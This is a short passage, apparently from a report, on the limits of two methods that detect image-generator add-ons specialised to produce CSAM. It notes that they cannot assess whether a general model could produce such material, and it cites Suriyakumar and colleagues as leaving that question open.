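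Both methods look for signs that someone has specialised an add-on. They do not test whether a general image generator can produce CSAM by combining ordinary things it has learned, or whether several harmless components could produce it together. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could assess a general model, as a developer would need to do before releasing one.
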